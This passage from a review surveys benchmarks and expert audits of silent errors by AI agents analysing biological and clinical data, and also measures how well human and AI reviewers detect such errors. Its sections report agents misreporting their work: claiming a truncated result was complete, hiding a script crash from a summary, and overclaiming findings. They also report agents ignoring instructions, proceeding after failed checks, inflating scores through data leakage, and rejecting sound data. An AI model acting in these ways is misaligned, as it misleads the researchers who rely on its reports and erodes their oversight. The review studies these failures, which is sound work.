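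Results also varied between runs on unaltered data. Fa and colleagues ran nine of the tasks three or four times each and compared the results using the Jaccard index (shared items divided by all items), as in the pathway comparison by Wijesooriya and colleagues. They report an average of 0.43, which is the score for two lists of 100 genes with 60 in common (60/140). However, the nine scores in their table average 0.48. Counting the tenth task, which they ran only once, as zero lowers the average to 0.43.

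Agreement ranged from 1.00 for the cystic fibrosis variant and 0.98 for differential expression in a yeast to 0.004 for the shared *Micrococcus* genes and 0.00 for the *E. coli* mutations. Some of this disagreement may be superficial. For *Micrococcus*, the index compared written descriptions of the genes, so different wording would count as a different result. High agreement also didn't mean that the agent noticed bad data, since the cystic fibrosis task was one of the three in which it missed the corruption.

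One run per fault with one model is weak evidence. If the ten faults were a random sample of the faults agents encounter, seven detections would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since GPT-5.2.

### When a database returns less than it holds

Agents also receive incomplete data from sources that nobody has tampered with. ToolUniverse is a software collection that connects agents to scientific databases. A request goes through a wrapper, a short program written for the agent, to the database's API, the interface for other programs. Either can drop part of the answer. In a September 2026 audit, Singh and colleagues checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper. At most ten occurred because the agent misread information it had received.

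In one confirmed failure, the agent searched the Electron Microscopy Data Bank, an archive of three-dimensional images of molecules and cells, and falsely claimed that a truncated result was complete. The archive holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. A researcher who used the result to count known structures of a particular kind could get far too low a number.

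An attentive agent might have suspected a problem with a result of exactly 1,000 rows, but other omissions leave no sign. The wrapper for a database of bacterial genomes removes the completeness and contamination scores, so an agent can't tell a good genome from a poor one or know that the scores exist. A better model would not help much with that omission. It might help with ChIP-Atlas, a database of proteins bound to DNA, where the agent mistook a score of 500 for a raw count. ChIP-Atlas scores equal −10 × log₁₀(*q*), where *q* is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 500 means a *q* of 10⁻⁵⁰.

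Singh and colleagues observed that the agent generally told the user about loud failures, such as a refused login, but often not about possible truncation. *AgentCheck* (2026) measured a similar contrast outside biology by giving five agents prepared tool responses. In 40 cases the response had a silent fault, meaning it was outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The best agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, handled 29 of these cases correctly and 76 of the 80 others. An agent that ran on a Llama model handled 13 of the 40 and 64 of the 80 correctly. When the agents were asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census, three reported the old figure as current. The other two noticed the year in the response and gave the latest figure.

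The ToolUniverse audit is better evidence of where information gets lost than of how often. The 91 failures make up 46% of the test cases, but that is not the rate at which agents meet silent failures in normal use, because Singh and colleagues first searched manuals, interfaces and bug reports for likely faults and then wrote queries to trigger them. They also chose the 15 databases because the documentation pointed to suspected faults they could test. Their agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose answers may leave out more than a larger model's would.

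### Three answers to the same request

*Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article Anthropic published in June, describes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 received the same request. The request was for Ebola virus sequences collected from human patients in Africa between 1 January and 20 June 2014, with limits on length and quality. The correct number was 266, but the model returned 106 sequences in one run, 15 in another and 5 in the third.

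The team then used each set of sequences to estimate when the outbreak began. The date comes from the root of a family tree of the viruses, which marks their most recent common ancestor. Sequences retrieved by hand gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. One of the model's two smaller sets gave 1922, an obvious error. Its largest set, which contained no sequences from Guinea, gave April 2014. That date is about three months too late but believable, so the best of the model's three retrievals was also the most likely to mislead someone.

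The example comes from VirBench, a set of 120 requests covering 40 pathogens. In *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026) took the correct counts from the NCBI Virus website, the main public source of viral sequences. They submitted each request three times to each of six agents, and an answer passed only if its count matched exactly.

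| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni, running on Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Luebbert attributes most of the variation to the database rather than to the models' reasoning. A virologist can apply the website's filters with a few clicks, but no single API offers them all. An agent has to combine several APIs and download records in batches of up to 1,000. It returns too few sequences if it stops partway and too many if it applies a filter wrongly. Some information is also in unexpected places. For example, three influenza sequences from Korea have an empty location field and "Asia" as their region, and "Korea" appears only in the virus name.

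To fix this, the team built gget virus, a program that reproduces the website's filters and returns the same answer every time. It raised every agent's score to at least 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with the tool scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 without it. A high score is partly expected, because the same team built the test and the tool, and the tool copies the website that supplied the correct counts. In the most common remaining error, an agent received a correct set of sequences and then filtered it again, incorrectly. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro ignored the instruction to use the tool.

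Without the tool, GPT-5.5 was wrong in about 9% of its runs, but its counts hardly changed between repeats, so a user who repeated a request could have taken a wrong count as confirmed. Nasri and colleagues measure stability as 1/(1 + σ/μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts for a request. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.00 on this measure, while the three Ebola retrievals would score a little under 0.5. VirBench graded only the counts, so it doesn't show how often the agents warned users that a set might be incomplete.

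### Problems the prompt does not mention

Models detect data problems fairly well when someone asks about them. In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted problems in public data tables and questioned six leading models about them. The models answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly. But researchers who give an agent a dataset usually ask a scientific question and rely on the agent to report any problems with the data unprompted.

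Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, compared hazards that were hinted at in the prompt with hazards that were not, using data from fields such as climate, finance and public health. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 76% of the hinted hazards but only 57% of the others. It nearly always reported inconsistent units but missed all 18 cases in which a file's format didn't match its documentation. The mislabeled fold-change column in the airway study was much the same kind of fault as these mismatches.

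Adding a planning step before the analysis and a review after it raised the share of unprompted hazards that the model reported from 57% to 74%, so the model could detect many of the hazards it had left out. Planning accounted for more than half of the accompanying rise in task scores, and retries after the review accounted for about 6%. A program decided whether the model had reported a hazard by searching its answers for keywords, so these rates measure disclosure and are weak evidence of whether the model dealt with the problem.

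*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test on biological data. It used real public datasets, with a sound and a defective version of each task. Both versions had the same prompt, so the prompt gave no hint of which was defective. One task concerned a chemical mark that covers long stretches of DNA. The usual software looks for narrow peaks by default. It runs normally on this mark and returns a list that looks complete, but it breaks the long stretches into fragments and underestimates how much DNA carries the mark.

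Models that recognized such a problem didn't always change their conclusions. The eight models, tested in September 2026, earned full marks for recognizing the problem in 425 attempts to verify an analysis, but in 126 of those (29.6%) they earned only half marks for reflecting it in their conclusions. The share ranged from 19.4% for Claude Opus 5 to 37.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Half marks can mean a vague warning rather than none, so not all of these were silent errors.

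The models also often rejected sound data, correctly accepting it in only 19 of 64 attempts. The test included sound datasets as controls because an agent that declared every dataset defective would catch every planted fault. GPT-6 Astra scored highest at handling defective data but accepted just one of its eight sound datasets, while Claude Opus 5 accepted five. If one dataset in ten is faulty, an agent that catches 90% of faults but raises a false alarm on 70% of sound data would raise 9 true alarms and 63 false ones per 100 datasets. Users who found seven out of eight warnings baseless would soon stop reading them, and a fault the agent reported could then do as much harm as one the agent never reported.

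### Carrying on after a failed check

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop or change course when their own checks fail. Its 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, which has explicit rules for when an analysis may proceed. For example, an engineer has to show that a gauge is precise enough before using it to study why products differ. Peng and colleagues prepared matching datasets that pass or fail such a check at the same point in the work. In October 2026, 13 models made the right choice at 92% of the points where they should have continued, and at 19% of those where they should have stopped or changed course.

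The models reported a correct value for the failed check at 272 of the points where they should not have continued, but at 201 of those 272 points they went on to a forbidden analysis or another wrong step. The scoring is strict because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the model disavows the result in its final report. Experts who read a sample of the reports from 11 of the models estimated that 47% of reports relied on invalid evidence at points where the model should not have continued (uncertainty range 31% to 61%).

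| Study | Noticed | Disclosed | Stopped or changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fa and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 7 of 10 corrupted inputs | Not scored separately | At least 2 of the 7 stopped, and at least 4 carried on |
| Singh and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Not scored | Usually for loud failures, often not for silent ones | Not tested |
| Chen and Arifuzzaman, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not scored separately | 57% of hazards without a hint | Not scored separately |
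| Huang and colleagues, eight models | 425 attempts with full marks | Conclusions fell short in 30% of those | Scored as part of the method |
| Peng and colleagues, 13 models | Correct check value at 272 of 676 points | About half of reports avoided invalid claims | 26% of the 272 points |

The rates in the table cannot be compared across rows, because a file full of Ns is much easier to notice than a missing field. But in the studies that tracked what agents did after noticing a fault, many of the failures happened after that point. A tool that only helps agents spot faults would not prevent those failures.

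Telling agents that they may stop helps some agents. When the prompt accepted a justified stop as a finished task, GPT-6 Astra made the right choice at 79% of the points where it should not have continued, up from 23%. But it also began to halt sound analyses, and its accuracy where it should have continued fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed at 23% with the same prompt.

Agents did far better on 16 tasks in genetics and gene expression, on which Peng and colleagues tested only GPT-6 Astra and two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna. Given a protocol, these models stopped at 62 of the 72 points where they should have stopped, and continued at 288 of the 306 where they should have continued. The gene-expression tasks included a check for batches that coincide with the conditions being compared, and on the first attempt the models stopped at all 12 points where they should have. In nine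 of the ten failures to stop, the model had correctly calculated that it should stop.

The wording of the protocol mattered most in the genetic studies, which compare the DNA of patients and healthy people. Differences in ancestry between the two groups can make harmless variants look like causes of disease, so an agent has to check for these differences before it tests any variant. The models stopped in four of six cases when the protocol explained what should happen after a failed ancestry check, but in none when it gave only the numerical thresholds.

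## Expert audits of complete analyses done by agents

Testers know where to look for a fault they planted, but when an agent analyzes new data, nobody knows in advance where any errors will be. An expert therefore has to read the plan, code and conclusions or redo the work. Such audits cover fewer analyses than benchmarks because each one takes a specialist's time. However, they can catch mistakes that benchmark designers didn't anticipate, including conclusions that don't follow from correct results.

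### Statements in Kosmos reports

Given a research goal and a dataset, the agent Kosmos repeatedly analyzes the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and produces three or four reports, in which each statement links to the code or paper it is based on. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to check the accuracy of statements in these reports.

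The team took 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative. Experts found 79.4% of them accurate, but the rate depended on the kind of statement. (The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages.)

| Kind of statement | What the expert did | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analyzed the data independently and judged whether the central idea held | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
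| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable, taking the results as given | 57.9% (11 of 19) |

The experts did not see the code or citations behind a statement, but their instructions told them that an AI system had written it. Edison Scientific, which develops Kosmos, organized the evaluation. The evaluation included no statements from human-written papers, so the results don't show whether people would have done better.

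One of the refuted statements is a clear example of a silent error. In data from an experiment on how cooling protects the brain, Kosmos reported a very strong and significant correlation between a type of membrane fat and the molecule carnosine in mice that the researchers had kept warm. The expert found a weak correlation with a p-value of about 0.3 and concluded that the agent had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice. The group had only five animals, so a couple of misplaced values could have created the pattern. (The expert's instructions said six.)

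Experts refuted 14.5% of the data statements, but this is only a rough estimate of the silent error rate. Some disagreements may have come from defensible choices, but an expert who made the same mistake as the agent, such as using the wrong background set, would have confirmed a false statement. Kosmos also started from data that people had prepared. The 2025 version could handle only about 5 GB and did poorly on raw sequencing files, so the audit hardly tested the early steps of a pipeline, where an agent might choose the wrong genome version or annotation.

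There is little independent evidence on Kosmos's accuracy. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a competing system, used 50 claims from Kosmos's work on an astronomy dataset to test whether AI auditors could find errors inserted into claims. The auditors did worse with Kosmos's records than with DiscoveryAgent's. The test measures how easy the records are to check, so it gives no error rate for Kosmos's own claims.

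### Correct results with unsupported conclusions

Eight of the 19 synthesis statements failed even though the experts had to assume that the underlying results were correct. In the mouse experiment, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fat in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos concluded that this shift was an adaptation that could help preserve cell membranes in the cold. The expert disagreed, partly because the level in untreated mice was in between, at 30.6%, and did not differ significantly from that in either group.

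Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistical significance as scientific value, and their evaluators found that it often made claims that were too strong. The accuracy estimate for synthesis is based on only 19 statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%, compared with 74% to 92% for data analysis. These ranges assume that the statements are independent, but statements from the same report are not.

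A conclusion is sound only if both the data statements behind it and the inference from them are sound. If errors in the two were independent, a conclusion drawn from one data statement would be sound about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.495), and one drawn from two would be sound about 42% of the time. Checking the code could raise these figures to 57.9% at most, because it does not correct faulty inferences.

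Each report contains three or four discovery stories, with about 25 claims per story. At 79.4% accuracy, about five claims in each story would be wrong, and readers would have no indication of which ones.

### Survival analysis on patients' eye records

The most detailed audit of an agent's code used clinical data rather than omics data (large-scale measurements of molecules such as RNA or proteins). *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes with wet age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The results are relevant to biology mainly for the steps that both kinds of analysis share, such as selecting samples and specifying a statistical model.

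Between February and July 2026, the team ran the model 27 times in three modes: an ordinary chat, the coding agent Claude Code, and the more autonomous Cowork. In nine runs, the model only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received a clinical goal, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. In the other nine, it received a plan the researchers had written. One of the 18 runs that included an analysis failed completely.

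A researcher with six years' experience in clinical data analysis compared the agent's numbers and code with a published study of the same data. The author who had done the original analysis confirmed the findings, and a clinician judged the written conclusions. Wu and colleagues do not describe any blinding. They counted differences from the published values and code that did not follow the plan as errors.

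The task was survival analysis, which studies the time until an event, such as an eye reaching a good level of vision. Some patients leave the clinic before the event happens. Their records are "censored", meaning that the analyst knows only that the event had not happened by the last visit. The main method was the Cox model,

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …),

where *h*(*t*) is the rate at which eyes reach the event at time *t*, *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline rate, and the *x* values describe the patient and treatment. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the factor by which the rate changes when *x* goes up by one unit. In the published analysis, reading five more letters on an eye chart at the start had a hazard ratio of 1.434, so the rate of reaching good vision was about 43% higher.

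All nine of the agent's own plans named suitable methods. But in seven of the nine runs that followed, the code selected 5,794 eyes for the first outcome instead of the 5,978 in the published study. The code used a strict inequality, such as "greater than" where "greater than or equal to" was correct. The same mistake had caused the shortfall in all six Chat and Code runs. A user who repeated the analysis and accepted the most common answer would have chosen the wrong number.

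The error that silently dropped 184 eyes had little effect on the main estimates. The median times hardly changed, and five of the seven runs gave a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter. That is equivalent to 1.436 for five letters (1.075⁵), almost exactly the published value. In a smaller study, or one in which the excluded patients differed from the rest, the same line of code could change the finding.

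When the team asked the model about the published study in a separate session, it gave the correct figure of 5,978 from its training data. Its reports still used the wrong number its code had produced.

### Good plans with faulty code

Better plans did not lead to better code. The most precise plan treated vision as a continuous measure in steps of five letters, but the script divided it into categories and crashed. The agent fixed and reran the script but did not mention the crash in its summary. Another of the best plans excluded the number of injections from the Cox model, but the code included it, which lowered the hazard ratio to 1.329. The least specific plan led to the correct number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine runs are too few to rule out a link between planning and coding, but Liu and colleagues also found no significant correlation in their tests on single-cell data.

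With a detailed plan from the researchers, seven of the eight completed runs now selected the correct number of eyes, but all eight included the number of injections in the model, which the plan had excluded with an explanation. An eye receives more injections the longer treatment lasts, so the total partly reflects how long the eye took to reach the outcome. In four runs, the hazard ratio dropped to between 1.22 and 1.26, and in the worst of these the benefit of five extra letters fell from 43% to 22%. The other four runs still gave about 1.43, so the same departure from the plan was a material error in only half of the eight runs.

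Neither these mistakes nor incorrect definitions of censoring produced a warning. The written results usually matched the execution logs, so a reviewer comparing the two would have found little to question. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the model's formula directly instead of relying on the plan.

Two of the 17 completed runs reached a seriously wrong clinical conclusion. One reported that the drug aflibercept was better at bringing eyes to good vision, while the published study had found no difference between drugs. In the other, the agent used Python instead of R and divided the follow-up periods into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. It then reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this paradoxical and offered an explanation, but did not check whether its code had caused the result. The same run also overstated the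 model's accuracy, reporting a concordance (the share of comparable pairs that the model puts in the right order) of 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the published study.

The published analysis had faults too. It treated eyes from the same patient as independent observations (pseudoreplication), and its data violated the Cox model's assumption that each hazard ratio stays constant over time. The agent repeated both faults and did not test the assumption in any of the original runs. When the researchers later asked for such diagnostic checks, it did them in 17 of 18 runs. An audit that only compared the agent's results with the published numbers would have counted these shared faults as correct.

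### Mistakes in other research tasks

*TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of agents on early drug research, includes a manual review of 1,834 failed runs. In most of them, the agent had inspected the data and done a plausible analysis but reached the wrong conclusion. Of the scientific errors the reviewers could identify, 71% involved the method or its calibration, such as a cutoff that was too loose or too strict. The reviewers knew that these runs had failed and didn't review successful ones, so the review breaks down the types of error but doesn't measure how often they occur.

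One task used a CRISPR screen, an experiment that disables many genes to find which ones cells need to survive. Short RNA guides direct the cuts, and some match several places in the genome. A model didn't remove these guides before combining the scores for each gene, so its list of essential genes filled up with families of similar genes. A researcher choosing drug targets from that list could waste months on genes that cells can live without.

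Another task concerned how cells break down proteins. The experiment had measured two kinds of chemical mark on proteins, phosphate groups and traces of ubiquitin, which tags proteins for destruction. The answer was in the ubiquitin data, but the agent analyzed the phosphate data, so even a flawless calculation would not have answered the question.

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found similar problems when agents reused neuroscience data. The agents rarely made simple execution errors. More often, they processed the data in an unsuitable way or misunderstood a variable, and many of these mistakes looked reasonable until someone inspected them carefully. Unlike the runs on the eye data, repeated attempts often contained different mistakes. Repeating an analysis could therefore expose some errors, but an error that recurs across runs could look like a confirmed result.

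Overstated conclusions were also common outside biology. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analyzed 800 runs, in which eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each attempted 100 research tasks. It identified overclaiming in 78.1% of the runs and circular validation in 69.0%, but use of unvetted data in only 22.4%. The paper counted a failure if it was considered established in the analysis of the run, even if it didn't change the result, so these rates don't measure how often findings were wrong. The high rate of overclaiming is still consistent with what the experts found in Kosmos's reports.

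### Why data leakage can produce the best score

According to the AI-generated summaries in SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an October 2026 study of 220 data science tasks found that most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure. Stronger models and more complex harnesses did not eliminate the problem, and solutions with leakage tended to report higher accuracy. The summaries are secondhand and give no separate result for biology, so they are weak evidence about biological analyses.

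The link between leakage and accuracy is expected, given the earlier example with random patient labels. *LeakBench* (2026), which tests agents on clinical prediction, also found that an agent can reintroduce classic mistakes while improving the score it has to maximize.

Choosing the best of several attempts makes this worse. Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 30% chance of leakage, and leaky models always score higher than sound ones. If a researcher runs five independent attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of choosing a leaky model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. In practice, sound models will sometimes score higher, but choosing by score still favors leaky ones.

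*Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes tests of Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out research autonomously. The tests found data leakage, misuse of performance measures, a tendency to choose easier benchmarks, and selection of results after the fact.

In a more recent audit, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by nine agents, as EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported in December 2026. They found integrity defects in 114 papers (84%), and none of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set. Only three agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. Integrity defects are a broader category than silent errors, so the 84% is not a silent error rate.

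### Reanalyses that agree with published papers

Agents do better when they reanalyze a question that a published paper has already answered. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote independent reports on 20 papers, one per paper. Among the 39 reports that could be compared with the original paper, the judge found none that contradicted the paper's central conclusion. It flagged three of the Opus reports for contradictions in supporting statements, but closer examination showed that these did not overturn the main findings.

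The result is encouraging, but the test was weaker than the expert audits. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also written 19 of the 39 reports. Two reports can also be free of contradictions just because one is vague. And the models' training data may have included some of the papers, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's included the results of the eye study.

The same work also checked whether other analyses might undermine the published conclusions. Of 579 findings that the agents had fully reproduced, 55 (9.5%) were linked to an alternative analysis that seemed to seriously weaken or reverse one of the paper's main conclusions. Two or more analysts raised such a concern for only 14 findings (2.4%). These assessments also came from a model and were meant to produce a shortlist for experts. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* presents three cases in detail. In one of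 them, the expert decided that the alternative analysis clarified the interpretation but did not change the conclusion.

### When a wrong answer affects the next decision

In drug research, an agent's answer may determine which compound a laboratory tests next. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent working on an ordinary question, whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small mistake and kept going. Mukherjee worries that a wrong answer can become the basis for the next decision, including which tools the agent uses and what evidence it considers.

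*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) used a controlled test to measure how far such an error can spread. A prediction tool scored 2,009 compounds for their risk of blocking hERG, a heart-cell channel whose blockage can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The agent Biomni, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, used the scores to pick the 402 riskiest compounds for measurement. In a separate task, it decided which compounds needed a laboratory safety test and which could advance without one.

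The testers altered the tool's internal state in two ways and produced eight sets of scores with each. The first alteration never changed the list of 402 compounds, but it changed the safety-test decisions in one set. The second changed the list in six sets and the safety-test decisions in six. It made only nine replacements to the list in total, and each swapped one known hERG blocker for another, so the list always contained 351 blockers. Counting the blockers would not have revealed the problem, even though the laboratory would have measured different compounds.

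Kosmos made a comparable mistake in real research, though on solar cells, when it miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's quality, from raw electrical measurements. The researchers had a table of fill factors to compare with the agent's values. In the instructions for a later run, they warned Kosmos about the mistake and told it to use the table's values if the two disagreed, unless it could identify and justify the cause of the discrepancy. A new biological analysis may not have a table like this to check against.

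Retractions are unlikely to show how often agents make such mistakes in published research, at least for now. The Duke, Chang and cancer microbiome papers were all retracted years after publication, and Kosmos appeared only in November 2025. Even when an error leads to a retraction, the notice may not mention that an agent wrote the code.

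## Why human and AI reviewers miss these errors

The experts who audited Kosmos and the eye-record analyses had the data and specific claims to check, whereas a journal reviewer usually has a finished manuscript and a few hours. Medical journals have tested how many errors such reviewers catch by planting errors in manuscripts sent out for review.

### What peer reviewers find in a manuscript

In *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt and colleagues sent every reviewer of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a write-up of an invented migraine drug trial containing 10 major errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a real paper that a medical journal had accepted. The 221 reports they received each mentioned two of the weaknesses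 on average. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none.

In the largest of these trials, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers at *The BMJ* three papers with nine major errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33% of the errors. Some received training after the first paper, but it made little difference.

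A reviewer who has found two fatal errors may not list the rest, so these counts could understate what reviewers noticed. But that doesn't explain most of the misses, because reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not reject the paper noticed that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with over 60% of those who rejected it.

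Reviewers also overlook missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. A checklist can help. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), junior researchers with an online checklist judged an average of 6.39 of nine reporting items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual review process.

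All of this evidence comes from medicine, and a careful reader could have found these faults in the manuscript itself. Many silent errors leave no trace there. A manuscript may name the wrong background set in its methods section, but the strict inequality that dropped 184 eyes from the survival analysis appeared only in the code. If a share *v* of errors is visible in what the reviewer receives, and the reviewer finds a share *d* of those, then checking catches

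*c* = *vd*.

With illustrative values of *v* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.3, *c* is only 0.15. If 30% of analyses were wrong before review, about 27% of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

### Code that reviewers rarely see or run

*PLOS Computational Biology* has required authors to publish the code behind their results since 2021, unless legal or ethical reasons prevent it. Nature Portfolio journals require a statement on whether the code is available. Code sharing is much rarer in medical research as a whole. *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing in the medical and health sciences* (Hamilton et al., 2023) combined earlier surveys and estimated that fewer than 0.5% of medical papers published since 2016 had shared their code publicly.

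A reviewer may not have run a paper's published code, and one who tried would often fail. Most of the biomedical notebooks that Samuel and Mietchen tried to rerun failed.

Reviewers can judge research much more accurately when they use the code as well as the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether machine-learning projects by two AI research systems each had a particular fault, such as data leakage. Half of the projects did. With only the finished paper, the model identified 47% of the faults and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound projects, which is little better than guessing. With the code and logs as well, it identified 78% and wrongly flagged 30%. For data leakage alone, detection rose from 47% to 83% and false alarms fell from 56% to 22%.

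These rates are probably higher than an ordinary reviewer would achieve with the same files, because the instructions specified which fault to look for and how to recognize it. The researchers had also planted many of the faults. But the same model judged the same kinds of projects both times, so the improvement must have come mainly from the additional records.

### People who check an AI's analysis

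A user who supervises an agent can usually see its code, but has to decide how closely to read it. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 analysts check a language model's work using its code, a written explanation, charts and the data tables. The analysts switched between following the procedure and looking for anything odd in the data. The study does not report how many errors they missed. At the time, an assistant typically answered one question with a short script, so the participants had far less to read than someone supervising an agent today.

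Seeing an AI's wrong answer first can make even experts less accurate. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on breast X-rays shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. A biologist who reads an agent's conclusion before checking the analysis could be biased in the same way, though reviewing a pipeline is a different task from judging an image in a minute.

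Later work supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 office and professional workers. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. People don't always judge their own thinking accurately, and the survey can't establish that trust in the AI caused workers to scrutinize it less.

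### How many errors AI reviewers find

AI reviewers can read a paper in minutes and have improved quickly. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models tested, found only 21.1% of the errors. Just 6.1% of its warnings matched a known error, so a user would have to read about 16 warnings, on average, to find one.

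SPOT provides little evidence about silent analysis errors. Son and colleagues removed errors that a reader could detect only with code or outside data. Of the 91 that remained, 64 were faulty equations or duplicated images, and only four concerned statistics. Most of the errors in the biology papers were duplicated images.

A year later, Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found most of the mathematical errors in SPOT. PAT divides a paper into parts and spends more computation on the difficult ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 29 SPOT errors in equations and proofs. PAT found 26, while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 on its own. The grading was more lenient than in the original test, and Gemini's training data may have included some of the retraction notices. The result is still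 a large improvement on o3, which found about 63% of SPOT's equation errors even with four attempts at each paper.

In other tests, researchers planted errors in recent papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) put 357 errors into 30 papers and counted false alarms by having each system review clean copies too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight fields, including genomics, but tested the strongest models on only three papers per field. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.

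| Test | Field | Errors | Best result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Ten fields, including biology | 91 real | 21.1%, o3 | 93.9% of warnings matched no known error |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Mathematics and computer science | 29 real | 89.7%, PAT | No figure for this test |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 177 planted | 70.6%, Skepthical | 2.8% of warnings on clean papers |
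| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 180 planted | 81.1%, GPT-5.5 | 13.0% of warnings on clean papers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields, including genomics | Planted | 71.6%, GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | No figure |
| Litvak | Psychology | 100 planted | 71%, GPT-5.5 | No figure |

The best AI detection rates are more than twice those of human reviewers in the medical trials, but the papers and errors were different. Language models wrote many of the planted errors, and other models may recognize such errors more easily. The false-alarm rates in astrophysics and machine learning are based mostly on AI judges' decisions and exclude warnings the judges considered ambiguous.

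How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues simply asked for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%. A shorter list of error types also improved detection, but at least 17% of the warnings on clean papers were false, compared with 9% or less for the simple request.

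Weaker models missed most errors. The reviewer in *ProReviewer* (2026), built on a small model, found 27% of errors when each paper contained just one, the best rate among the systems compared. The two models in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, found 12.1% of 145 errors, or 22.2% when the instructions stressed verification. Neither found any of the errors that reversed a trend, which is discouraging for biology, where comparisons are easy to reverse.

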